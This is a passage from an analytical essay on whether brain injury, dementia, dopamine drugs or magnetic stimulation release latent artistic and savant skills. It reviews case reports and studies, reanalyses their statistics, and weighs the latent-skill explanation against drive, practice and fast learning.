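Professional artists are useful for telling these changes apart because their earlier work survives. The neurologist Anjan Chatterjee and his colleagues devised a scale on which judges rate properties of a painting, such as its realism, depth and abstraction. In 2011 they used it to compare the work of three professional painters before and after a stroke. The paintings became more abstract and less realistic, with looser brushwork. De Souza and colleagues list these three painters in their table under "change" rather than improvement or decline, which seems right.

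A painter's style can change simply because they can no longer manage fine detail. Katherine Sherwood, an American painter, lost the use of her right hand after a stroke in the left hemisphere and taught herself to paint with her left. *Artistic Skills Recovery and Compensation in Visual Artists after Stroke* describes her later work as energetic and fluid, and her earlier work as full of intricate detail. Some painters may also misjudge what they have painted. *Neuropsychology of Aesthetic Judgment of Ambiguous and Non-Ambiguous Artworks* reports that, in an experiment, right-hemisphere strokes impaired people's ability to assess properties such as realism and depth but did not change which pictures they liked.

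Other artists' work hardly changes after a brain injury. Georges Braque and Oskar Kokoschka were both well known before they suffered brain injuries in the First World War, Braque on the left side and Kokoschka on the right. Braque did not paint for nearly a year. Both then carried on in the same genre with the same skill and creativity as before, according to *Braque and Kokoschka* (Zaidel, 2017).

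New artists have no earlier work for comparison, so researchers have to judge their skill against other people's. De Souza and colleagues attempted this with an 83-year-old retired dental secretary in Brazil who had the behavioural variant of FTD. She had never been notably interested in art, but she began to draw compulsively every day. The researchers gave 20 of her drawings to 12 professional artists and told them nothing about her illness or training. On scales from 0 to 10, the artists gave the drawings an average of 6.6 for creativity and 5.4 for technique.

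The artists disagreed widely. For technique, one gave her an average of 10.0 and another gave her 0.0. They found most of the drawings beautiful and carefully done, but also called them naive and infantile, and one compared them to the work of a six-year-old daughter. Two of the 12 artists have identical averages, to one decimal place, on all nine scales, which would almost never happen with independent judges. If one set is a copying error, removing it raises the average for technique only slightly, to 6.0.

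A bigger problem is that the judges saw no one else's drawings. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives relative scores, so a 6.6 means little without something to compare it to. If they had mixed in drawings by healthy women of her age who also drew every day, the scores could have shown whether hers stood out. The scores do show that some professionals admired her work without making allowances for dementia.

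When the researchers compared her drawings from 2010–11 with those from 2012–13, all her scores had risen, while her language and independence had declined. Only the increases for abstraction, novelty and obsessiveness were statistically significant, and none of those would quite remain significant after a strict correction for testing nine scales. Her technique did not improve significantly, so the drawings are weak evidence for any gain in skill, whether sudden or learned.

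A small controlled study, reported in an abstract from the *2nd Brazilian Symposium on Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration / 2009*, found that FTD patients did worse than healthy people on artistic tasks. Anauate, Bahia and colleagues asked six patients and three healthy people to copy a landscape by the Impressionist Alfred Sisley and then make a collage of it. The patients averaged 16.3 for the copy and 20.1 for the collage, compared with 20.6 and 24.6 for the healthy group. The patients were also about 11 years older on average, and results from groups this small can easily be misleading. Still, the finding fits the usual pattern, in which the disease makes people worse at art.

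Case reports can give the opposite impression. In de Souza and colleagues' review, 11 of the 19 published patients with failing temporal lobes took up an art, two increased their existing output or ability, six kept an ability they had, and none declined. Five of eight artists with Alzheimer's disease declined. Part of this contrast is probably real, since FTD often spares the ability to judge shapes and positions and Alzheimer's disease often damages it. But doctors are also much more likely to publish a report about a dementia patient who starts painting than one who stops.

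### Creativity tests

Results from one creativity test count against the idea that damage to the frontal lobes makes people more creative in general and that their relatives notice it only in art. In 2010 de Souza's group gave the Torrance, a standard test, to 17 people with the behavioural variant and 17 healthy people of similar age. The test asks for many ideas, in words and in drawings, and scores the number of ideas, the number of categories they fall into and how rarely other people think of them. The patients did worse on all three measures, in both words and drawings. Patients with less blood flow in parts of the frontal lobes had lower scores.

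*Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Fusi, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five studies that used tests of this kind, and all five showed a decline. Katherine Rankin and colleagues' 2007 study is the most relevant because it included nine patients with the semantic variant, the group in which new artists are most common. These patients did very poorly at turning incomplete shapes into pictures. Nine patients with the behavioural variant did about as well as healthy people on most of the measures.

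These results are strong evidence against a general gain in creativity, but weaker evidence against a gain in a few exceptional people. If one patient in 40 becomes an artist, a random group of 17 patients has about a two-in-three chance of including no artists. In 2014, de Souza and colleagues noted that nobody had yet given such tests to one of the exceptional patients. The tests are also especially difficult for people who are losing their knowledge of objects. Someone who no longer knows what a brick is will struggle to think of ten uses for it, but might still paint a good landscape.

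Some patients with damage confined to one area of the brain become more original. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* (Jung, Mead and colleagues, 2013) summarises an experiment by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues with 40 patients. Those with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in language, scored high for originality. Among patients with damage farther back, originality was higher when the damage was on the left. Damage to the middle of the right frontal lobe lowered originality.

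This is probably the best controlled evidence that parts of the left hemisphere suppress unusual ideas. It is still limited, since only seven patients had damage confined to the inferior frontal gyrus, left or right. These tests also count an answer as original if few other people give it, even if the answer is very bad. In the 2010 study, de Souza's group found that some of the patients' unusual responses came from repeating themselves or from sexual disinhibition.

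Jung and colleagues also summarise the experiment with 56 patients that Kutsche and colleagues later reused. Patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, did unusually well on a task in which people score higher for not borrowing from examples they have just seen. They did poorly on originality and practicality, so their success on that task does not show that they had good ideas of their own.

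### Whether to call it creativity

Dahlia Zaidel, the psychologist who wrote about Braque and Kokoschka, thinks researchers in much of this literature confuse creating things with creativity. In *Creativity, brain, and art* (Zaidel, 2014), she reviews about 50 professional artists with damage to one side of the brain and concludes that most went on working but did not become more creative. She finds no sign of creativity in the published pictures by the new artists, and argues that people who produce so much should experiment and improve, as Rembrandt and Van Gogh did. In her view, new ideas require an intact store of knowledge, which brain damage disrupts.

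Zaidel's standard is too demanding for the question here, because she requires creative work to influence society, and very few healthy painters manage that. Her distinction between skill and creativity also allows a patient to satisfy premise 1 by painting conventional landscapes extremely well. She is not entirely consistent about the professionals, either, since she writes that their creativity did not diminish after the damage, and then that creativity is highly sensitive to damage, more so than skill.

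Zaidel suggests that some patients take up art to communicate once they begin to lose language. This could explain the woman with two scans, who started making pictures after she had trouble finding words. It does not explain why Adams began years before any language loss, or why four of the 17 San Francisco artists began before they had any symptoms. It also does not fit three patients with the semantic variant in de Souza and colleagues' table who took up poetry, rhyming or other writing even though the disease was damaging their language.

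Zaidel also suggests that these patients had artistic talent all along. She argues that if loss of inhibition were enough, there would be far more artists among people with dementia, and Friedberg's figures support the same point. Such talent would be a kind of latent ability, but Zaidel regards remarkable talent as inborn and relatively rare. Her view therefore supports premise 5 for a few patients but counts against premise 6.

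The harshest view of the new art is that it is "pseudo-creative", meaning that symptoms of the disease happen to produce things that look like art. For example, a patient who repeats actions fills a page with leaves, one who has lost social restraint chooses shocking subjects, and one who plans poorly produces a strange composition. De Souza and colleagues find signs of repetition and poor planning in the Brazilian woman's drawings.

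The pseudo-creative reading explains many odd features of the pictures, but not why so few patients make any. Disinhibited behaviour and repetitive activity are common in FTD. If they were enough to produce art, the artists should show more of them than other patients do. In Friedberg and colleagues' study, they showed less. 53% of the artists were disinhibited, against 75% of the matched patients, and 47% had abnormal motor behaviour, against 61%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are the opposite of what this reading predicts. A craving for one particular activity may matter more than these general symptoms.

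In *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, Didic, De Anna and colleagues (2026) reject a sharp distinction between pseudo-creative and creative work. They describe Patrick, a French physiotherapist whose behaviour began to change at 53. He collected shells, bits of metal and other discarded objects on long walks, and stitched or glued them onto hats, shoes and jackets. Some neighbours thought his rummaging by the bins was shameful. His wife Ana, a doctor, decided to go along with his behaviour, and a cousin and a theatre director made a documentary about him. He died at 67, after developing motor neurone disease.

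Didic and colleagues argue that normal and abnormal behaviour lie on a continuum, and that the work of Van Gogh, Ravel and Dostoevsky might not have been possible without unusual brains. They are right that an unhealthy cause does not make a picture bad. Several of the artists who judged the Brazilian woman's drawings liked the repetition because it gave the pictures rhythm. But all three men worked hard at their art for years, so their example doesn't show how a disease might affect the art of a beginner.

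How much control the patient has matters more for premise 1. A skilled artist can fill a page with leaves and can also draw a single leaf, or a face, on request. A patient who can produce only the page of leaves may make an attractive picture without having much skill. Reports of new artists with FTD describe what patients chose to make, but rarely what they could do on request.

Patrick's hats may have been very good. Ana found his creations "strangely beautiful", but Didic and colleagues did not ask independent judges to compare them with anyone else's. They count his work as creative partly because it was therapeutic for him and helped him stay in touch with his family. By that definition, any new hobby that comforts a patient is creative, even if the results are clumsy, so a reader could accept their argument and still doubt that he had acquired a skill.

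## Drive, practice and fast learning as the rival explanation

A patient can paint well after brain damage without ever having had a latent skill, provided there was enough time to learn. Premise 3 says there was not. The rival account says there was, and it has three steps:

1. Damage or disease changes what a person wants to do, by creating a craving for one activity or removing interest in others.
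2. The person spends many hours a day on that activity.
3. They improve as anyone would with that much practice.

Case reports usually give the time since the injury in weeks or months, but the hours of practice matter more. Someone who takes a two-hour evening class for 50 weeks paints for 100 hours. Someone who paints for ten hours a day reaches 100 hours in ten days, and after ten weeks has painted for as long as the evening student does in seven years. This comparison favors the rival explanation, because people usually learn less per hour from concentrated practice than from practice spread out. But even at half the benefit per hour, a patient could make several years of amateur progress in one summer.

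Illness can give people free time to practice as well as a craving to do it. Some writers attributed Katherine Sherwood's success after her stroke to changes in her brain, but according to Discover, her artist friends credited her 20 years of earlier painting and the "ample time to paint" she had while recovering.

### Tommy McHugh

Tommy McHugh, a Liverpool builder, had been a street fighter and heroin addict, had served time in prison, and had never been interested in art. In 2001, when he was about 51, an artery in his brain bled and nearly killed him. When he began talking again after a week in a coma, he spoke in rhyme for months, according to CBS News' *Man Emerges From Coma a Compulsive Artist*.

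Mark Lythgoe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues described McHugh's case in 2005. Chatterjee (2006) summarises their report in *The Neuropsychology of Visual Art*. McHugh drew hundreds of sketches, mostly of faces, then moved on to large drawings that sometimes covered entire rooms, but he kept to a few themes. A visitor quoted in Mind Hacks' *Brain haemorrhage inspires creativity* (2007) found paintings on every square foot of McHugh's living room walls and ceiling, and more in the kitchen and up the stairs. CBS News reported that McHugh painted for up to 18 hours a day.

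*Change of Mind* (Giles, 2004) reports that McHugh had an IQ in the normal range but had trouble changing tasks. He easily listed furniture when a psychologist asked him to, but when she asked him to switch to animals, he kept naming lamps and sofas. Lythgoe's team thought this tendency to persist was critical to the emergence of his art, and it would also explain why he drew so many faces.

Nobody knows exactly what the haemorrhage did to his brain. CBS News reported a theory that it had altered his temporal lobes, but his CT scans showed nothing unusual. He could not have a more sensitive MRI scan because surgeons had put a metal clip on the artery and the magnet might have moved it. His trouble with switching suggests frontal lobe damage, though that is an inference from his behaviour.

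McHugh is a clear example of the first two steps, a sudden craving followed by enormous amounts of practice. The evidence for the third step, fast learning, is thinner because these accounts do not compare his first sketches with later ones. Alice Flaherty, a neurologist who studied him, doubted that he had a hidden talent and pointed out that he had had no interest in art, but a lack of interest could keep a talent hidden. Her remark to CBS News about her other patients is more useful. She said that some had clearly not cared about art or music before and "had to learn it as they go".

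Chatterjee also describes Franco Magnani, who, like McHugh, became fixated on a subject after an illness. At 31, Magnani had a feverish illness, probably a brain infection, and then painted hundreds of realistic scenes of Pontito, the Italian town where he grew up. He painted nothing else and rarely talked about anything else. Chatterjee argues that in several disorders the new art comes from obsessive traits that people happen to express through pictures.

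### Fixed interests in right temporal disease

Dementia clinics can study such traits in groups of patients. When FTD mainly affects the right anterior temporal lobe, patients lose the ability to recognise famous people and read emotions. Many also become devoted to a few activities, such as cleaning, collecting, religious practice, watching the clock or making art. *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy* (Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues, 2025) cites an international survey of case records in which 78% of these patients showed this devotion early in the disease. It also cites a patient with the semantic variant who wrote for more than eight hours a day.

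Ulugut and colleagues scanned 22 patients with right temporal disease and 48 healthy people at rest. Activity in a region of the right frontal lobe was more closely linked to activity in part of the right parietal lobe in the patients than in the healthy people. These regions belong to a network that helps people keep their attention on a task, and the disease had largely spared it. Patients with a stronger link scored higher for fixed interests (a correlation of 0.63). The score had almost no correlation (0.04) with the strength of a second network, which the disease had weakened.

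This fits the first step of the rival account, but the scores are crude. Four researchers calculated them from clinical notes by multiplying variety (1 for activities in a single field, 2 for several) by frequency (1 for occasional, 2 for daily). A patient who only paints, all day, every day, scores 2, while one who cleans and writes every day scores 4. The scale therefore gives a low score to the narrow devotion that matters most here. The difference between patients and healthy people was also significant only at a threshold not corrected for the many places tested. And months of concentrating on one activity might strengthen the link, rather than the link causing the concentration.

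Ulugut and colleagues did not measure artistic skill, but Didic and colleagues, who described Patrick and his decorated hats, call the Ulugut study experimental confirmation of paradoxical facilitation.

The range of activities is more informative than the scans. If the same disease makes one patient watch the clock and another paint, a change in motivation explains both, while a released artistic skill explains only the painting. A change in motivation would also help to explain why so few patients become artists, since fixed interests are common but art is only one of many possible ones. Earlier experience may influence which interest a patient develops, as nine of the 17 San Francisco artists had some previous interest in art or were already artists.

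One finding suggests that the change may involve more than motivation. In a 2011 experiment that Ulugut and colleagues cite, people with semantic dementia searched for a target among distractors more efficiently than healthy people when the display became crowded. Either stubborn concentration or a real gain in visual processing could explain that result, and either would help someone draw a street.

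### Art on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and motivation. Patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which imitate it. These drugs can cause compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Less often, patients take up art, and Zaidel attributes their high output to the same obsessive tendencies.

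*Creative thinking and cognitive estimation in Parkinson's disease* summarises earlier reports on two groups of these patients. In the first, 20 people with Parkinson's and one with restless legs syndrome began artistic activities after starting the drugs. The second included 11 people who had started or increased their art on the drugs and then had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to relieve the movement symptoms. The operation allowed doctors to cut their medication by 68% on average, and a year later only one of the 11 was still creative.

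That is close to the reversal test for premise 5, and the paper presents it as a clear sign that the drugs were driving the art. The operation complicates this, since electrodes deep in the brain could also affect motivation. More importantly, the researchers classified patients by the art they produced, so these patients, like the Israeli accountant, may have lost only the urge to make art.

*Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity* describes a woman who seems to have kept her ability after her craving to paint subsided. On high drug doses, she became addicted to painting, bought materials compulsively and ended up in hospital. After surgery and a lower dose, she kept making art, mostly sculpture, and found it calmer and more satisfying. This would fit with the drugs having supplied the urge and her having learned the skill, although she had painted before the high doses.

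*Impulse Control Disorders and Dopamine-Related Creativity* describes a latent-capacity explanation from Margherita Canesi and colleagues, who suggested that Parkinson's drugs may bring out innate skills in a predisposed subset of patients. If a drug directly released creative ability, patients might do better on creativity tests while taking it. In *Creative thinking in Parkinson's disease*, Colautti, Magenes and colleagues (2026) combined ten studies that gave such tests to medicated patients and healthy people. The patients scored 0.1 standard deviations lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the ten studies tested patients both on and off their medication and found no difference.

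An average over all patients could hide a gain in the few who become artists. Canesi's group compared patients who had taken up art on the drugs with patients who had not. The new artists gave more elaborate answers, and in one of two studies their answers were also more original. Healthy artists also scored higher than other people, and Colautti and colleagues suggest that regular artistic practice may raise these scores. The new artists may also have been more inventive all along. Neither explanation involves a skill that the drugs released, and only tests from before the patients started the drugs could distinguish the two.

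There is some evidence that the drugs can affect quality as well as output. *Evolution of visual art with dopaminergic therapy* describes a patient whose pictures came to look more like the model as his dose rose. It argues that steadier hands probably don't explain this, because he could already paint straight lines and the main improvement was in the content. But he may have been regaining an ability he had before his illness, and practice on the earlier pictures may have improved the later ones.

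### Practice and obsession in savants from childhood

If drive and practice can produce savant skills, people who have had such skills since childhood should also tend to be driven. James Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*. They gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with a savant skill, 36 autistic adults without one and 31 people with neither autism nor a savant skill.

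The savants scored higher than the other autistic people on one of four measures of obsessional traits, the one covering worry and getting things "just right". They also reported more sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations, and a stronger interest in systems. They did not report worse social skills, which counts against a competing theory that savants have more time to practise because they pay less attention to other people.

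These results only modestly support the rival account. The participants reported their own skills, and the questionnaires measured traits rather than hours of practice. The measure on which the savants stood out also covers slowness in dressing and belief in unlucky numbers, which have little to do with skills such as playing the piano. Earlier studies disagreed about whether savants are more obsessional than other autistic people. The gift may also cause the obsession, since a child who discovers an unusual ability may find it so rewarding that they become obsessed with it.

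Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe described in 1977, is the hardest case for a theory based on practice to explain. She was drawing lifelike horses by the age of three. According to Chatterjee, she never went through the usual stage of simple, schematic figures, and her skill did not change much over time. She drew hundreds of horses, always copying from pictures, but a three-year-old has had little time to learn. Her drawings became more ordinary as she acquired language. Chatterjee suggests that knowing less about what horses are helped her see their shapes, an idea close to Snyder's.

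Nadia's case makes it plausible that some children can draw well without years of training. We can't infer much from it about a middle-aged builder, because her brain had developed differently since infancy and her skill did not appear after an injury to an ordinary brain.

### How calendar calculation works

Working out the weekday of a date decades ago takes very little arithmetic, though few people can imagine how they would do it. Calendar calculation is therefore weaker evidence for untrained skill than it seems. Treffert used it as an example of knowledge that savants never learned.

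Take 17 August 1979, the date usually given for Orlando Serrell's accident. 1 January 1979 was a Monday. The seven months before August had 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 31 = 212 days, so 17 August was day 229 of the year, which is 228 days after 1 January. Whole weeks do not change the weekday, so only the remainder after dividing by 7 matters:

228 = (32 × 7) + 4

Four days after Monday is Friday, so 17 August 1979 was a Friday.

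With practice, this becomes easier. The 212 days before August are 30 weeks and 2 days, so a calculator can simply remember "2" for August. Adding the 16 days from 1 to 17 August gives 18, which again leaves 4. The numbers for the twelve months of an ordinary year are:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

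Months with the same number start on the same weekday. For example, if 1 March is a Sunday, so is 1 November. In a leap year, every date after February falls one weekday later than it otherwise would.

Adjusting for the year is also simple. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so the next 1 January falls one weekday later, or two weekdays later after a leap year. Between 1901 and 2099, the calendar repeats every 28 years. Someone who knows the twelve month numbers and the starting weekdays of 28 years can name the weekday of any date in that period.

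Savants do not have to work out the weekday this way, and few can explain what they do. Some may remember a great many dates and count from the nearest one, but there is evidence that they use the calendar's regularities. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment in which savants named the weekday of 1 November faster if the previous question had been about 1 March, which falls on the same weekday every year, than if it had been about 1 September. Memorising each date separately would not produce that pattern. A child who spends hours a day with a calendar has plenty of chances to notice which months match.

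Hughes and colleagues also taught people without the skill to name the weekday of a date. The participants were 13 autistic savants with other skills, 10 autistic people without a savant skill and 35 non-autistic people without a savant skill. An online session of about 35 minutes taught them three rules for dates in 2015, and they then took a test of 40 dates. The non-autistic group got about 77% right, the savants 74% and the other autistic participants 58%, where guessing would give 14%. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

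The savants did no better at this than the other groups, and on the harder questions they were slower, taking about 18 seconds per date against 12 for each other group, perhaps because they checked their answers more. With only 13 savants, the test could have missed a moderate advantage, and half an hour is too short to show who would excel after a year.

The participants were still far from prodigious, since they knew the rules for only one year and needed many seconds to answer. Even so, premise 3 is very weak for calendar calculation. If ordinary adults can learn to do it for one year in about half an hour, a person preoccupied with dates for months has ample time to learn other years and become fast.

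### Skills that appear within days

Defenders of the latent-capacity hypothesis can reply that some skills appear too soon for practice to explain them. Derek Amato reportedly played the piano fluently four or five days after his accident, and the Israeli accountant described by Pacific Standard was drawing while still in hospital. Jason Padgett's vision changed soon after he was attacked, though his drawings came later.

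Ordinary learning would be a poor explanation if someone reached a high standard in a few days, but most reports give the date of the first picture, not of the first good one. A craving to make pictures can start overnight, so the rival account predicts an early first picture. Adults are also rarely complete beginners. Amato, for example, already played guitar.

The rival account is also incomplete, because people who practise equally do not become equally good. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined studies of deliberate practice and found that it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in musical performance between people. So a patient who becomes very good probably had some aptitude as well as a craving. That aptitude would be a readiness to learn rather than a finished skill.

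The damage or the drug might also make someone learn faster. Dopamine helps the brain learn from reward, so a patient who finds painting thrilling might learn more from each hour of practice, as well as practicing for more hours. Such a patient could improve very quickly without having had any skill at the start.

A careful record of the first weeks could distinguish these possibilities. Such records are scarce, according to Lythgoe, quoted by Giles, because neurologists who have no interest in art often do not follow these patients up. Keeping one would take little work. From the first day, a relative would photograph every picture, including the ones the patient threw away, and note how long the patient spent drawing. The patient would also spend 15 minutes a day drawing an unfamiliar object chosen by someone else. A few dozen healthy beginners would do the same daily task and practise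 for as many hours, and judges would rate all the drawings blind.

If the patient were learning at an ordinary rate, they would start at about the beginners' level and improve about as much per hour. A patient who learned faster than normal would start at the same level but improve faster. If the damage had released a skill, the first few drawings would be far better than the beginners' and close to the patient's own later standard. An ordinary talent that the patient had never used would produce the same pattern. If the brain later recovered, the daily task could help to separate these last two explanations, because a patient who had lost the urge to draw could still manage 15 minutes. A skill that depended on the damage should fade with recovery, while an unused talent should remain.

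Brain damage can also release drive and skill together. The accountant felt an overwhelming urge to draw and also said that he suddenly saw objects differently. If the damage made shapes and shadows more vivid to him, drawing might have become easier and more absorbing, and he would then have practiced more. A craving to draw therefore doesn't rule out a released ability, but it means that practice could also explain the skill, so the ability need not have been there already. In a patient with both the drive and a released skill, the first day's drawings would be the best measure of what the damage had released, and later improvement would mostly reflect learning.

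## Access to raw perception, and the magnetic stimulation experiments

The best way to test premise 6, that everyone has the same latent ability, is to experiment on healthy volunteers. Snyder has a theory of why savant skills should exist in every brain. Between 2003 and 2009, he and other researchers published four experiments that used magnetic pulses to look for such skills in a total of 54 healthy people.

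The theory, privileged access, has four steps:

1. The brain works out fine detail about whatever a person sees or hears, such as the edges and shading of an animal.
2. It uses the detail to recognise the animal and attaches a concept, "horse".
3. The brain regions that handle concepts then suppress the detail, so the person is aware of a horse but not of its exact outline.
4. If damage or stimulation weakens those regions, the person regains conscious access to the detail and can use it.

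Nearly everybody can recognise a horse, so on this theory nearly everybody has the detail. Snyder explains the third step by arguing that a brain that relies on labels can decide faster what to do. Someone who glimpses a lion needs to know that it is a lion and has little use for the exact curve of its back. He also points out that people find it easier to draw a face when it is upside down and so harder to recognise. That fits the theory, but people may simply look more carefully at an upside-down face when they copy it.

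### Which skills the theory could explain

Realistic drawing is the best candidate for a skill that access to raw perception could improve. Untrained adults tend to draw what they know about a horse, such as four legs and a mane, instead of the shapes in front of them. Someone who became aware of those shapes could draw the horse more realistically, provided they could already control a pencil well enough.

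Number estimation fits the theory less well. Snyder cites Oliver Sacks's account of autistic twins who saw matches fall on the floor and said "111" in unison. The theory's first step is doubtful for exact numbers, because a brain has to work out edges to recognise anything but has no comparable reason to count 111 matches. Better access to detail might improve a rough estimate without producing an exact count.

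The theory explains absolute pitch only in part, because people still have to learn the names of the notes. It explains little about playing an instrument, since a pianist who hears a sonata in perfect detail still has to know how to move their fingers. It doesn't cover composing. Snyder calls savant skills "a form of reproduction" and regards them as largely imitative. This is a large gap, because music was the principal skill of a quarter of the congenital savants in Treffert's registry.

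### Better perception instead of better access

The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran told Discover that "everyone in the world was skeptical" when Snyder and Mitchell published the theory in 1999. Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, and his colleagues attribute savant skills instead to what they call enhanced perceptual functioning. They argue that autistic people perceive some things better than non-autistic people do and rely more on perception when they think.

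Good evidence supports the first part. *How do we reconcile the seemingly contradictory theories of Gestalt language processing* summarises findings that autistic people are better on average at telling musical pitches apart and at finding a target among distractors. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered*, 58% of autistic people in one study had a perceptual ability that stood out from their other abilities. Far fewer autistic people are savants, so good perception alone is not enough to make someone a savant.

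Mottron's group therefore added a second stage, "veridical mapping". On this account, an autistic person notices that two sets of things, such as letters and speech sounds, have the same structure, and memorises which items go together. Meeting one item then brings its partner to mind without deliberate calculation. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a nine-year-old autistic boy who was outstandingly good at estimating weights. He said he compared each object with a 35-gram cereal bar. This worked for objects under 10 kg, but his accuracy differed for heavier ones, as one would expect if he was using a small reference weight he had learned.

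Bouvet and colleagues tested FC, an autistic man in his twenties with an IQ of 68. He named all 60 isolated notes correctly and gave the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates. When they asked how he did it, he pointed to a keyboard and explained that C is Monday, D is Tuesday and so on up to B, which is Sunday, and that the next C is the next Monday. They then played him notes paired with weekdays, half of which did not match his system, and he judged all 168 pairs correctly.

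FC's system can't be present in every brain, because the names of notes and weekdays are human conventions. He also had plenty of time to learn, as he had been interested in calendars since he was six and carried a small electronic piano everywhere as a boy. His own explanation of how he works out dates is probably incomplete, since calling Monday "C" does not reveal which dates are Mondays. But it relies on things he had learned, whereas Snyder holds that savants read off their answers without active learning.

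Snyder's theory predicts that weakening a healthy volunteer's concepts should reveal a skill within minutes. According to Mottron's group, most volunteers have no savant skill to reveal, because they have neither the unusual perception nor the memorised pairs. Enhanced perception seems to explain autistic savants better, especially those who calculate dates. But it is a theory about autism, and it does not explain why someone with ordinary perception would start to draw after a stroke at 46.

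### Drawing and proofreading under the coil

Snyder and five colleagues reported the first experiment in *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003). They gave 11 right-handed male students 15 minutes of low-frequency rTMS. The students drew a dog, a horse or a face from memory before the stimulation, during it, immediately after it and 45 minutes later, with one minute for each drawing. Four students' drawings changed markedly, and some of these had returned to normal after 45 minutes.

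Only eight of the 11 students had a sham session, and those eight included only two of the four whose drawings changed. For the other two, there is no way to tell whether sham stimulation would have had the same effect. The comparison between real and sham stimulation therefore depends on two people, whose drawings changed after the real pulses but not after the sham. If a change were equally likely in either session, both people's changes would fall in the real session one time in four.

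It is also unclear whether anyone drew better. The 2003 abstract calls the effects "stylistic changes", while Snyder discusses them in 2009 under the heading "Induced drawing skills". A student drawing his fourth dog in little more than an hour may try something different out of boredom. Snyder's 2009 account mentions no judges who rated the drawings without knowing which followed real stimulation.

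Drawing from memory is also an odd test of the theory. With no horse in view, the students had to rely on what they knew about horses, which is the kind of knowledge the pulses were supposed to weaken. Two of the San Francisco patients with the semantic variant of FTD sculpted animals that lacked the features of any particular species, so temporarily imitating their condition might be expected to make a horse drawn from memory less like a horse. Asking the students to draw an object in front of them would have tested access to raw perception more directly.

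The same 11 students took a proofreading test, whose answers could be marked right or wrong. They read familiar proverbs in which a small word appeared twice, as in "a bird in the the hand". Without stimulation they almost always missed the repetition, even after seeing the proverb several times. Two students became noticeably better at spotting it during or just after stimulation, then did comparatively poorly 45 minutes later, a decline that practice would not explain. These two were also among the four whose drawings had changed, and neither improved after sham stimulation.

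The theory predicts this result, because a reader who pays less attention to the meaning of a proverb should see more of the words. But the result comes from two people, and someone who expects to notice more may read more slowly. Good readers also miss a repeated "the" when their attention lapses, so noticing it falls far short of a savant skill.

Expectation is a serious problem in the published accounts of what stimulation feels like. In *Savant for a Day*, a 2003 New York Times Magazine article, Osborne describes drawing a dog four times while Snyder operated the stimulator. Snyder recounts that Osborne could hardly recognise the drawings as his own. Snyder calls him a participant, but he was probably not one of the 11, who were all university students. Osborne was a journalist who had come to write about the theory, and Snyder had proposed it, so Osborne's vivid report is not enough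 to distinguish the effect of the pulses from the effect of what he had been told.

### An independent team, and several skills at once

Young, Ridding and Morrell stimulated the frontotemporal area in 17 people and tested a wider range of skills (*Switching skills on by turning off part of the brain*, 2004). Five people improved during the stimulation, in skills including drawing, mathematics, calendar calculation and memory for facts.

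None of the three researchers had worked on Snyder's 2003 experiment, so this study is the nearest thing to an independent replication. But testing several skills gives each person several chances to improve by luck. Suppose a volunteer has a one in ten chance of doing noticeably better on any one test by luck. With four tests, about 34% of volunteers would improve on at least one, or nearly six people out of 17.

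The mixture of skills is also hard to explain by privileged access. Weakening concepts might help someone see the shapes in a face, but it is unclear why it would help with arithmetic or with finding the weekday of a date. A general increase in alertness could improve all four skills, and the coil's clicking and tapping on the volunteers' heads may have caused one, since the improvements occurred during the stimulation.

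Neither experiment suggests that the effect is universal. Only a minority of volunteers changed in each, four of 11 in one and five of 17 in the other. With only 11 people, the first result is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about one in ten to seven in ten. Failed stimulation might explain why the other volunteers did not change, but they would still provide no positive evidence for premise 6.

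### Guessing the number of dots

The experiment on number estimation is the most impressive of the four. Snyder and his colleagues showed 12 people a screen with 50 to 150 blobs for 1.5 seconds, too briefly to count them, and asked how many there were. Each person made 20 guesses before the stimulation, 20 immediately after it and 20 an hour later. Each person did this twice, once with 15 minutes of real rTMS over the left anterior temporal lobe and once with a sham. A guess counted as accurate if it was within five of the true number.

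Ten of the 12 participants guessed more accurately just after the real stimulation than before it. Eight of those ten were worse again an hour later, and none of the eight showed the same rise and fall in the sham session. *Rare counting ability induced by temporarily switching off brain region* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that one woman went from no accurate guesses out of 20 to six, and another participant went from three to ten.

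Snyder puts the probability of such a result by chance at less than one in 1,000 (p = 0.001). The calculation behind this figure is easy to reconstruct. If stimulation has no effect, each person is equally likely to do best before it, just after it or an hour later. The chance of doing best just after the real stimulation is then 1/3, and the chance of not doing best just after the sham is 2/3. The chance that one person does both is:

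1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9

If C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 12, the chance that at least eight people show the pattern is:

sum, for k = 8 to 12, of C(12, k) × (2/9)^k × (7/9)^(12−k) = 0.0012

This is about one in 800. It rounds to the published 0.001, though it is slightly more than one in 1,000.

The assumption that all three times are equally likely to be best may be wrong, because people often improve with practice and then get tired, which would make the middle score best more often. The sham session controls for this well. If a person has the same chance, p, of doing best in the middle of either session, the chance of the favoured pattern is p × (1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Even at 1/4, the chance of finding the pattern in at least eight people would be only about one in 360.

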